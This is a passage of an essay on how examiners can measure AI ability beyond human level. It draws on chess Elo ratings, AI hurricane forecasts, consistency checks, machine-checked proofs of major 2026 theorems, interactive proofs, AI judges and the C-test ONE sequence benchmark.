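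The exam can't show that an AI has greater depth than all humans. For every question with a correct answer key, somebody already knows the answer or can work it out, so an AI with full marks has only matched that person on each question. The exam has a ceiling, as IQ tests do, and harder questions of the same kind wouldn't raise it above the best human experts. The examiners would need questions that nobody has solved, such as open problems in mathematics, but they would have no key for marking the answers.

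A partial exception is that an AI can be right where the answer key is wrong. Zhai and colleagues treated extreme disagreement between models and the key as a reason to recheck an item. If experts recheck it and agree with the AI, the AI has beaten the question's author in the author's own speciality. That shows the AI was more able than one expert on one question, but not that it was more able than the experts who recognised the correction.

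## Chess games and hurricane tracks

Humanity's Last Exam has a ceiling because somebody must be able to work out each answer before the examinee gives it. Tests based on hurricane forecasts or chess games don't need such a person. Anyone with a satellite picture on Thursday can check Monday's forecast of where a hurricane would be, and the rules of chess settle who won. An examiner can therefore mark performances she could never have matched, which contradicts premise 3 of the first argument, that judging an answer takes as much ability as producing it.

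### Rating players by their results

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist, devised the rating system that most chess organisations use. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 400 points raises the stronger player's expected score to about 0.91, and a lead of 800 raises it to about 0.99, because every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. After a game, a player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is a constant, usually 10 for top players. Calculating this change requires no knowledge of how to play chess. For example, when K is 10, a player who draws against an opponent rated 400 points higher scores 0.5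 instead of the expected 0.09, and gains about four points.

The best humans have ratings of roughly 2,850 and the best chess programs roughly 3,650. The formula predicts that the human would score about one point in a hundred games, perhaps from two draws. But humans earn their ratings against other humans, and programs earn theirs against other programs. Because the formula uses only differences, adding 300 points to every program's rating wouldn't change any prediction about games between programs. The 800-point gap therefore depends on the starting point chosen for the programs' list. The programs are certainly far stronger, but their predicted score of 0.99 points per game is not very reliable.

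Elo's formula has the same shape as the item response curve for IQ tests, with an opponent in place of an item, and weak opponents cause the same problem as easy items. If there were no draws, a program 800 points above the human champion would win all hundred games of a match 37% of the time, and a program 1,200 points above him would do so 90% of the time, so a clean sweep does little to distinguish the two programs. Games between programs distinguish them much better. If program A takes 91% of the points against the champion, and program B takes 91% against A, then B is about 800 points above the champion, even if B and the champion never play. Stronger examinees thus provide harder items, and some newer tests extend this idea by having examinees set each other questions.

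The method assumes that strength is a single quantity. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, all three end up with the same rating, and the formula wrongly predicts even games. The game also has to be hard enough for stronger players to do better. Two competent adults always draw at noughts and crosses, so a superhuman player would get the same rating as either of them.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

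Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) is about a spectator who can't follow the play. He compares Kasparov with "Mr. G", a grandmaster who isn't a contender for the world title. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels apart. If he had to guess either man's next move, he would pick whatever looked best to him, so his guess would be the same for both. When he calls Kasparov the better player, he means that he expects the game to end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. If Kasparov is 200 points ahead, his expected share of the points under Elo's formula is 76%. If Mr. G takes half the points over a hundred games, the spectator has good reason to think he was wrong, even if he didn't understand a single move.

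According to *The Level Above Mine*, levels of intelligence far above one's own are hard to tell apart. That may be true for someone who judges chess players by watching their moves, but counting their wins still shows which players are stronger.

The spectator's position is called Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer whose editor rejected his story about a superhumanly clever character because nobody could write one. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes it as being less confident about an agent's exact actions and more confident about their outcome. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play just as well by making those moves. But its programmers knew it would try to win, and they could expect it to beat most people.

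Arbital makes the point clearer with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each move, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue then picks a move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue. Your expectations can differ because you can't work out everything that follows from each move. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you have probably missed its merit, but when RandomBlue makes one, it is probably a blunder.

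One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that we can also predict that a pinball will end up in the hole without predicting its bounces, and asked whether gravity is "really such a genius". Another replied that one could calculate where the ball ends up from the right odds for each bounce. The RandomBlue example shows that an observer's odds for each of a chess player's moves aren't enough to predict how the game will end.

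A third reader's comparison with thermostats is harder to dismiss. We can predict that a thermostat will keep a room at 20°C without predicting when the heating will come on. A predictable outcome shows that something reliably reaches one goal, which may take very little intelligence. Likewise, a chess rating of 3,650 doesn't measure how well a program would do at anything other than chess.

### Forecasting hurricanes

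The forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center now work alongside a program whose forecasts are often more accurate than theirs. Every six hours while a storm lasts, they predict where its centre will be at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, analysts use all the data on the storm to determine the path it took, called the "best track". The center's *Forecast Verification* defines a forecast's error as the distance between the predicted position and the position on the best track.

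Google DeepMind developed the program. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry explains in Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) that the program starts from a snapshot of the atmosphere and forecasts from patterns in weather records going back to 1940 and in the tracks of past storms. Conventional models instead solve equations for the movement of air and heat, which takes hours on a supercomputer.

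Lowry compared the forecasts up to 6 September 2026 in *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026). DeepMind's model predicted tracks better than the official forecasts did, by as much as 30% at five days, and about matched them on storm strength. In mid-October, Lowry reported in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) that the model was still ahead on tracks in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

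The most recent full comparison by lead time is for the 2025 season, for which the Center published its final figures in March 2026. It comes from *Forecast Verification Report*, in which Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) scored both on the same set of forecasts. The errors are averages in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km).

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
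|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 36 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 35.2 | 34.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 60 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 46.7 | 42.0 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's model had the smaller error in 13 of the 16 comparisons. Google DeepMind (2026) says that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The 2025 Atlantic results fit this, since DeepMind's model had an average error of 66.5 miles at three days and the European weather centre's physics-based model had an average error of 65.2 miles at two. DeepMind's model had a smaller lead over the human forecasters, about nine hours, since their error reached 66.5 miles at about 63 hours.

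In the tables by Cangialosi and colleagues, DeepMind's model beat the official forecasts of storm strength in 2025 at three of the eight lead times in the Atlantic and at none in the eastern Pacific. This is a weaker result than Local 10 reported when it wrote that the model beat them at most lead times.

Some of these differences could be luck. The Atlantic averages at five days come from 59 forecasts, made six hours apart during a small number of storms. Consecutive forecasts for the same storm tend to go wrong together, so there are far fewer than 59 independent results, and the official forecast's 4.6-mile lead there means little. The 2026 season was also lopsided. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms in the Atlantic, only one of which, Isaias in October, became a hurricane. The September comparison therefore included no Atlantic hurricanes. The eastern Pacific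 had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes, according to Commander (2026), in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*. Still, DeepMind's model has now been ahead on tracks in two seasons and two oceans, which is unlikely to be luck alone.

The best track used to score forecasts is also imperfect. Analysts smooth it, so it can be five to ten miles from the storm's actual eye. That is a large part of a 20-mile forecast error at 12 hours, but it hardly matters at three days, when forecast errors are much larger.

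### Trusting a model nobody understands

The forecasters didn't need to know how the model works to do any of this. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, Meszaros (2026) quotes Lowry calling such models a "black box". Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher in Miami, admits in the same article that he is uncomfortable because he doesn't know why the answers are right. Both still rank DeepMind's model as the best because of its record. Norcross recalls in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that for most of the 2025 season forecasters didn't know how much weight to give it. In 2026 the Center added it to some of the blends of models that guide its forecasts (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

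A forecaster can also learn from scores alone which of a black box's predictions to trust. The European centre's own AI model predicted hurricane tracks very well in 2025, but it was no better at predicting strength than a simple baseline that uses no information about the current atmosphere. Explaining the poor strength forecasts took experts, who blamed training data that made hurricanes look weaker than they were.

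The comparison is slightly unfair to the human forecasters, because accuracy isn't their only goal. An official forecast that jumped back and forth every six hours would be useless to a mayor deciding whether to evacuate a town, so the Center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had smaller track errors overall, but its forecasts swung back and forth while the official forecast moved gradually east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center who compiled the season's figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. On the other hand, the forecasters can usually see DeepMind's latest forecast before they issue their own, so they could have tied with it by copying it.

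### When experts supply the answers

Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines someone in 1970 who wants to track the progress of chess programs. The best of them, Mac Hack VI, can win some tournaments but is no match for a grandmaster. The obvious method is to have grandmasters grade the programs' moves. This would have worked for decades, because programs that played more like grandmasters were better. By the late 1990s it would have begun to fail, since the moves grandmasters approved of weren't always the ones that won, and ten years later their grades would have been meaningless. Progress in chess could still be measured only because programs can play each other.

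Medicine often uses the method that would have failed in chess. Developers test a diagnostic program on scans that experts have already labelled. Suppose that, out of 1,000 scans, 100 show a cancer that radiologists can see and 20 show one that only the program can detect. The program flags exactly those 120. The answer key counts the extra 20 as false alarms, so the program scores 98%, while a radiologist who agrees with the key scores 100%. If someone checks on the patients a year later and the 20 cancers have become visible, the program's score rises to 100% and the radiologist's falls to 98%. Manheim doubts that anyone would bother to check.

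He sees a worse problem with treatment. If a program recommends a drug that doctors consider harmful, they will refuse to prescribe it, and nobody will find out whether it would have worked. A hurricane follows the same path whether or not anyone believes the forecast, but a patient's outcome depends on what the doctor does. A randomised trial could settle the matter if the doctors are willing to run one.

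The chess method of scoring by outcomes can work outside competitive fields, although Manheim says it doesn't. His own cancer example shows that time can correct an answer key. The method needs clear results that arrive soon enough and often enough for luck to average out. Chess meets all of these conditions, and hurricane forecasting, which isn't competitive, meets them fairly well. An economic reform may never produce a clear result showing whether it was wise, and the result of a forecast for 2100 will come too late to help anyone who must decide today.

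Luck can make it hard to tell which of two forecasters is better, even after hundreds of questions. Suppose one forecaster is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and another on 55%, and their errors are independent. They would have to answer about 780 questions before the expected gap between their scores was twice its standard error. That would take a little over two years if one question resolved each day, and more than 3,000 years if the questions were about who would win each US presidential election.

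Outcomes can have a ceiling too. Manheim points out that self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers but must obey the same speed limits. The accident figures can't show whether such a car would still be safe at speeds no human could manage.

### Checking answers against each other

When no result is available, an examiner can still look for contradictions. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed testing AI systems against logical rules that people understand, even if they can't judge the individual answers. They tried this on chess positions, forecasts and legal decisions. A chess program gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse again, though a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added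 a felony to his criminal record.

An examiner needs very little ability to spot such mistakes. If two equivalent boards get different verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong, though she may not know which. If this happens with 8 pairs out of 100, at least 8 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, so the program is right on at most 96% of them. A consistency check therefore sets an upper limit on an examinee's reliability, unlike a perfect score on an IQ test, which sets a lower limit on its ability.

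Passing the check proves much less. A program that rates every chess position as equal passes because it gives equivalent boards the same evaluation. A forecaster who says 50% to every yes-or-no question passes any check that compares a question with its opposite, though asking him about three candidates for the same office would reveal the inconsistency, since their chances can't add up to 150%. Failing doesn't show that an examinee is weak either, because a chess program can occasionally contradict itself and still beat every human.

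Paleka, Tramèr and several others took the idea further in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), which measures a contradiction by how much money a gambler could make from it. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50%. A gambler could charge the forecaster 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 50p for one that pays £1 if it stays dry. He collects £1.10, pays out £1 and keeps 10p whatever the weather. The researchers found that AI forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate. If that holds generally, an examiner could roughly estimate a forecaster's accuracy without waiting years for the results.

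Consistency could stop being a sign of accuracy once developers start aiming for it. They could have a program estimate only the chance of rain and subtract it from 100% to get the chance of no rain. The two would then always add up to 100%, but the forecast of rain would be no better than before.

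## Machine-checked proofs of 2026

Consistency checks can expose an examinee's mistakes but can't confirm that an answer is right. In mathematics, an examinee can supply that confirmation along with the answer. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of maths and the rules of logic. Such a proof is a certificate, which lets a weaker party check the answer it comes with. In 2026 AI systems produced certificates for theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. These proofs are the clearest cases so far of examiners confirming an ability greater than their own.

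### Checking a factorisation

Suppose an examiner asks which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to 8,051. An examinee who tries the primes in order will fail with the first 22 and succeed with the 23rd, 83. The examiner can check the answer with a single multiplication, 83 × 97.

The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them grows with the size of the number. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the school method takes about 90,000 one-digit multiplications, which a laptop does in a moment. Recovering the primes by trying every smaller one would take more than 10²⁹⁶ divisions. Better methods exist, but nobody has published one that can factor numbers of this size on today's computers, and the encryption system RSA relies on that. In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) takes seriously the rumours that AI labs have broken codes now in use, but has no specific information.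 If the rumours are true, finding factors has become easier, but multiplying them is still enough to check them.

Nobody has proved that finding such answers must be harder than checking them. Most experts think computers can't quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, but this question, known as the P versus NP problem, is still open.

Other answers are harder to check than a factorisation. An examinee who has found a fast method can demonstrate it by running it, but one who says that no fast method exists needs a proof, because there are infinitely many methods to rule out. The examiner then needs a way to check that proof.

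### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language and proof checker that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura created. In simplified form, this is how it checks a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

1. The author writes the statement in Lean's language: if a = 2k and b = 2m, then a + b = 2n for some whole number n.
2. The author writes the proof: take n = k + m, and use the distributive law to get 2k + 2m = 2(k + m).
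3. Lean's kernel, the small core program that does the checking, looks up the distributive law, xy + xz = x(y + z). It puts 2, k and m in place of x, y and z, and compares the result with the author's line.
4. The kernel accepts the proof if every step matches a rule. If the author had taken n = km, no rule would turn 2k + 2m into 2km, and the kernel would reject the proof.

The kernel can check the proof without the author's reason for choosing k + m. The proof of a famous conjecture has the same kinds of steps, but many more of them, so checking it takes more time and no more insight. An author who can apply any of ten rules at each step has to find a proof among 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of 50 steps, while the kernel has to check only the one it receives.

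A simple program may still need a big computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent the blogger a machine with 96 processor cores.

Checkers can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar exploited a bug in Lean's kernel to produce a "refutation" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. A second checker accepted it. Paulson (2026) added in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed.

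Lean's developers responded with a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it accepts no contradictions, provided that ordinary set theory contains none. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, warns that the software used to build con-leche could still have bugs, so Lean now also includes a version in a second programming language. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts how mathematicians used con-leche to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A bug in a checker is like a wrong answer in the key of Humanity's Last Exam, but it does less lasting damage, because once somebody fixes it, anyone can recheck all the old proofs.

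### VP ≠ VNP

The first of two results from November 2026 concerns square grids of numbers, called matrices. A 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has determinant ad − bc and permanent ad + bc. For larger matrices, the permanent adds every product that takes one entry from each row and each column, while the determinant adds half of these products and subtracts the other half.

A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The minus signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find the determinant of an n × n matrix with about n³/3 multiplications, or about 2,700 when n is 20. The fastest known methods for the permanent take roughly 2ⁿ steps, which is about a million when n is 20 and 10³⁰ when n is 100.

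In the late 1970s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut. Lance Fortnow explains the conjecture in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). An algebraic circuit computes a formula using only additions and multiplications, and it can reuse intermediate results. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas whose circuits grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³ or n⁵⁰. VNP includes VP, and the permanent is among its hardest members, so the two classes differ exactly if the permanent is not in VP.

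Anthropic released an AI-written proof of this on 23 November, and OpenAI released another later that day, as Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs circuits of size at least

2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3)),

where c is a positive constant and the logarithm is to base 2. The power of n on the right isn't fixed. It rises with n, very slowly but without limit, so it eventually passes 3, 50 and any other number. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3 and is slightly weaker. Both are far below 2ⁿ, so how hard the permanent really is remains unknown.

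The theorem has one exception, for number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are the same there, so the permanent equals the determinant.

Both companies published Lean versions of their proofs, which Aaronson thinks certify the results well beyond what journals normally require. Experts had put the most effort into a long-running programme to separate the permanent from the determinant using algebraic geometry, but Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry.

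### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The school method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, or 8 when n is 2. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7. A computer can apply his method to large matrices by splitting each one into four blocks, then repeating the process inside each block. Doubling n then multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, which gives about n^2.81 operations.

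The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices can approach. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries. By 2024 researchers had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI settled the question. In October the company published a method with exponent 9/4, and several researchers soon proved the result again in their own ways. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) is one of the explanations written for other experts.

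On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n² is 100 million, n^(9/4) is a billion and n³ is a trillion. The paper includes a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n, which is 500 million for two matrices this large.

The proof works by contradiction. A better method could be used to repeatedly compress networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until they were smaller than another theorem allows. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was less surprised by the value of ω than by the existence of a proof that it exceeds 2. He had expected proving this to be about as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

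The Lean version covers slightly less than the paper, leaving out division and the bound for each size. It treats a method as a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, and proves that the exponent is 9/4 in every number system that mathematicians call a field. Leaving out division doesn't change the exponent in infinite fields, because Strassen showed in 1973 how to do without it. On 5 December the audit site Go Check Yourself reported in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) that it had rebuilt the Lean proof and that two separate checkers had accepted it.

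### What the checker leaves to people

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people wanted proved. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena shows a Lean version that looks right but allows zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it could pass the kernel's check.

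A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because a proof of it can pass. If somebody stated Fermat's Last Theorem with "n is a multiple of 4" instead of "n is 3 or more", the kernel would accept an argument that Fermat found in the seventeenth century. Xena also reports that OpenAI published Lean code with 290 papers in October, and that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

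A committee of five experts faced this problem when OpenAI sent them a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal theorem was a bit too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. To write these tests, the members had to understand the question very well but didn't have to be able to answer it.

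They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. Lean can't detect this because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the ideas.

A kernel doesn't identify which results matter, either. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the matrix paper also contained the solution to an old problem about logic circuits, and that nobody at OpenAI noticed until two outside mathematicians read the proof.

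People may take years to understand some of these proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, on OpenAI's proof of a conjecture she had worked on for much of her career. The proof had a Lean certificate, but she found it "impossible to read" without AI help.

### Questioning an untrusted prover

An examiner who can ask questions can check even more than one who only reads a proof. Suppose a colour-blind examiner has two balls that look identical to her, and a man tells her that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and he would get all 20 of 20 rounds right about once in a million attempts. So if he gets them all right, she can be almost certain that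 the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

In an interactive proof, a fast but weak computer, the verifier, questions a prover that has unlimited computing power but that it has no reason to trust. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that the verifier can use this method to check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. Nearly all experts believe that this theorem, known as IP = PSPACE, covers far more problems than the verifier could solve alone.

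The theorem relies on a method for checking enormous sums. Take a formula with 100 inputs, each of them 0 or 1. The prover says that its values for all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations add up to T. The verifier can't add them up, so it proceeds as follows:

1. It asks for the total as a formula s(x) in the first input alone, with the other 99 already summed.
2. It checks that s(0) + s(1) = T.
3. It picks a large random number r and asks the prover to justify the value s(r), which is a sum over only 99 inputs.
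4. It repeats this until no inputs are left, and works out the last value itself.

If T is wrong, a prover who passes step 2 must have given a wrong formula for s. Two different formulas with no power above x³ agree for at most three values of x, so with a random r, the next total the prover has to justify is almost always false too. If the verifier picks each r from a billion numbers, the chance that a false T passes all 100 rounds is less than one in three million.

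Fortnow helped invent this method, which was first used to check the value of a permanent. With it, a weak verifier can check the permanent of a large matrix, even though the best known ways of computing it are too slow to be practical.

### Language models as judges

Most AI answers to research questions come without a formal proof. For *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 82 open problems, 46 in maths and 36 in physics, and gave seven AI models up to 12 hours on each. Four of the seven, all language models, then judged every attempt, including their own, without an answer key. The table shows how many problems each judge rated as solved.

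| Examinee | Judge: GPT-5.6-Sol | Judge: Kimi-K3 | Judge: GLM-5.3 | Judge: Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

All four judges ranked GPT-6-Astra first, but its solve rate ranges from 11% to 18% depending on the judge. They disagree more about the other models. GPT-5.6-Sol put itself clearly second, while the other three judges placed Qwen3.8-Max ahead of it. GLM-5.3 solved one problem according to GPT-5.6-Sol and five or six according to the other judges. GPT-5.6-Sol may be better at spotting gaps in other models' arguments, or it may favour models from its own developer, OpenAI. No human experts checked the verdicts, so the counts aren't enough to tell which explanation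 is right.

Of the 15 problems that at least one judge thought GPT-6-Astra had solved, all four judges agreed that it had solved eight. That agreement is encouraging, but if the judges make the same mistakes, it is weaker evidence than four independent verdicts would be. In one attempt, for example, Kimi-K3 tested its program for a counting problem against a second program, and the two agreed because both contained the same error.

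### How much a solved problem shows

The proofs of November 2026 refute the first argument's conclusion that no test shows ability beyond the human level. Humanity's Last Exam could only show that an AI knew more than any one person. In these proofs, AI systems did what the combined efforts of mathematicians over about half a century had not, and a simple program confirmed the result.

But most questions have no certificate. No kernel can check a medical diagnosis or an economic reform plan. An examiner can make hard questions with certificates by starting from the answers, for example by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors, but that doesn't help with questions whose answers nobody can check.

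Solving an open problem, even with a certificate, sets only a lower bound on an examinee's ability. A problem may stay open because it is extremely hard or because people overlooked a workable approach. The proof alone doesn't show how much harder a problem the same AI could have solved. On 24 November, Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that settling P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine". A day later, when the matrix result was also out, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

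## C-test ONE and SepaRank: tests without an abler examiner

An open theorem makes a hard test question, but judging how hard is difficult until somebody has proved it. A test with a higher ceiling would need many questions that nobody can yet answer, and a way to tell how hard each one is. Researchers published two very different designs for such a test in 2026. In C-test ONE, the examiner starts from the answer and calculates how hard it should be to find. In SepaRank, AI models write questions for one another and earn points when the others disagree about the answer.

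### Starting from the answer

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, built C-test ONE out of sequence puzzles like those in IQ tests. The examiner makes up a rule and writes out the sequence it produces. Examinees see the first part of the sequence and have to give the next five terms. One item begins like this:

1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday, 3 stars, salty, wednesday

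Examinees see four more terms, ending with "2 stars". The sequence rotates between Michelin restaurant ratings, the basic tastes and the days of the week. "Bitter" has already appeared, so the next five terms are umami, friday, 3 stars, sweet and saturday.

The examiner doesn't have to solve such a puzzle, because she knows the rule before she writes the sequence. Google's AI model Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote all the rules in C-test ONE, but when it took the test without access to them, it got only 54% of its attempts right. So premise 3 of the first argument, that judging an answer takes as much ability as producing it, is false for this kind of question.

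### Difficulty in bits

A puzzle that its author can't solve may still be easy for someone else. The examiner therefore needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on who has solved the puzzle. Hernández-Orallo uses Kt, a measure that the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed.

Suppose someone with no insight at all looks for the rule by trying every possible program, starting with the shortest and gradually allowing more running time. If the right program is ℓ bits long and runs for t steps, the search takes up to about 2^ℓ × t steps. Kt is the logarithm of this number:

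Kt = ℓ + log₂ t.

For a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps, Kt is 20 + 10 = 30 bits, and the search takes about a billion steps. Each extra bit of Kt doubles the number of search steps. If several programs produce the same sequence, Kt is the lowest total among them.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the original C-test of 1998, the programs ran on a tiny imaginary computer whose language had no words for the days of the week, so a rule about them would have been very long. C-test ONE uses a language model as the computer and ordinary English as the programming language. The lower the probability the model assigns to a word, the more bits the word adds to the program's length. A word with a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 adds 10. The number of steps is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the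 model writes before it reaches the answer.

The description's length also depends on the terms that examinees can see, since it only has to supply what those terms don't show. For the item with the stars and tastes, the computer was Qwen3-14B, a small language model. Without help, it got the stars and days right but went back to "sweet" after "bitter". The hint "basic tastes", which takes 30.8 bits, made no difference. The hint "5 basic tastes" takes 31.6 bits, and with it the model answered correctly after 1,184 tokens. Since log₂ 1,184 is 10.2, the item's difficulty is 31.6 + 10.2 = 41.8 bits. Describing the rule to someone who had seen none of the sequence would take 131.5 bits.

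### Ruling out other answers

Sequence puzzles often have more than one good answer. After a, b, b, c, c, the rule "write the nth letter n times" predicts another c, but "write a once and every later letter twice" predicts d. The two rules are about equally simple, so Hernández-Orallo rejects the item. A sixth letter would rule out one of them.

A rival rule fits all the visible terms of a series but continues it differently. Showing more terms can never rule out every rival, because anyone can add "except that the next term is z" to the intended rule. Hernández-Orallo therefore calls an item unquestionable if every rival takes more bits to state than the shortest correct rule plus a margin. The margin is the length of the shortest possible exception clause, which is 20.6 bits for Qwen3-14B.

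For the stars and tastes, the limit is 131.5 + 20.6 = 152.1 bits. When only five terms are visible, a rival that repeats those five terms forever takes 138.9 bits, so the item fails. When 13 are visible, every rival takes at least 165.0 bits and the item passes, so examinees see 13 terms.

This check is more careful than Hoeflin's check of his box-of-marbles problem, but it covers only the rivals somebody has thought of. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote six rivals for each length it tried, and a more able examinee might see a simpler one. One item that passed the check also reads as a nursery rhyme, and Hernández-Orallo thinks this is why the examinees fail it.

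Even the item with the stars and tastes is debatable. The visible terms contain sweet, sour, salty and bitter, the four tastes on the traditional Western list, and the most common wrong answer was to start again with "sweet". The answer key marks this wrong because a rule that specifies four tastes is more complex than the limit allows, but a person who gave that answer could reasonably disagree.

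### What the models scored

Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote 151 sequences. It got the same sequence when it ran the rule again in 107 cases, and 71 of those were unquestionable. Qwen3-14B then had to continue each sequence correctly from some description of the rule, which confirms that the rule leads to the answer. It did this for 51 items, which Hernández-Orallo calls certified.

Twelve models took the test, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Each had three attempts per item and had to get all five terms right. The table shows their average success on the certified items.

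| Difficulty in bits | Items | All twelve models | Six strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, where −1 would mean that success always fell as the bit count rose. Hernández-Orallo also fitted a curve to each model's results and defined the model's ability as the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. This is about 160 bits for GPT-5.6-sol and 87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Ten of the models also appear in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For those ten, the rank correlation between ability and index score was +0.76.

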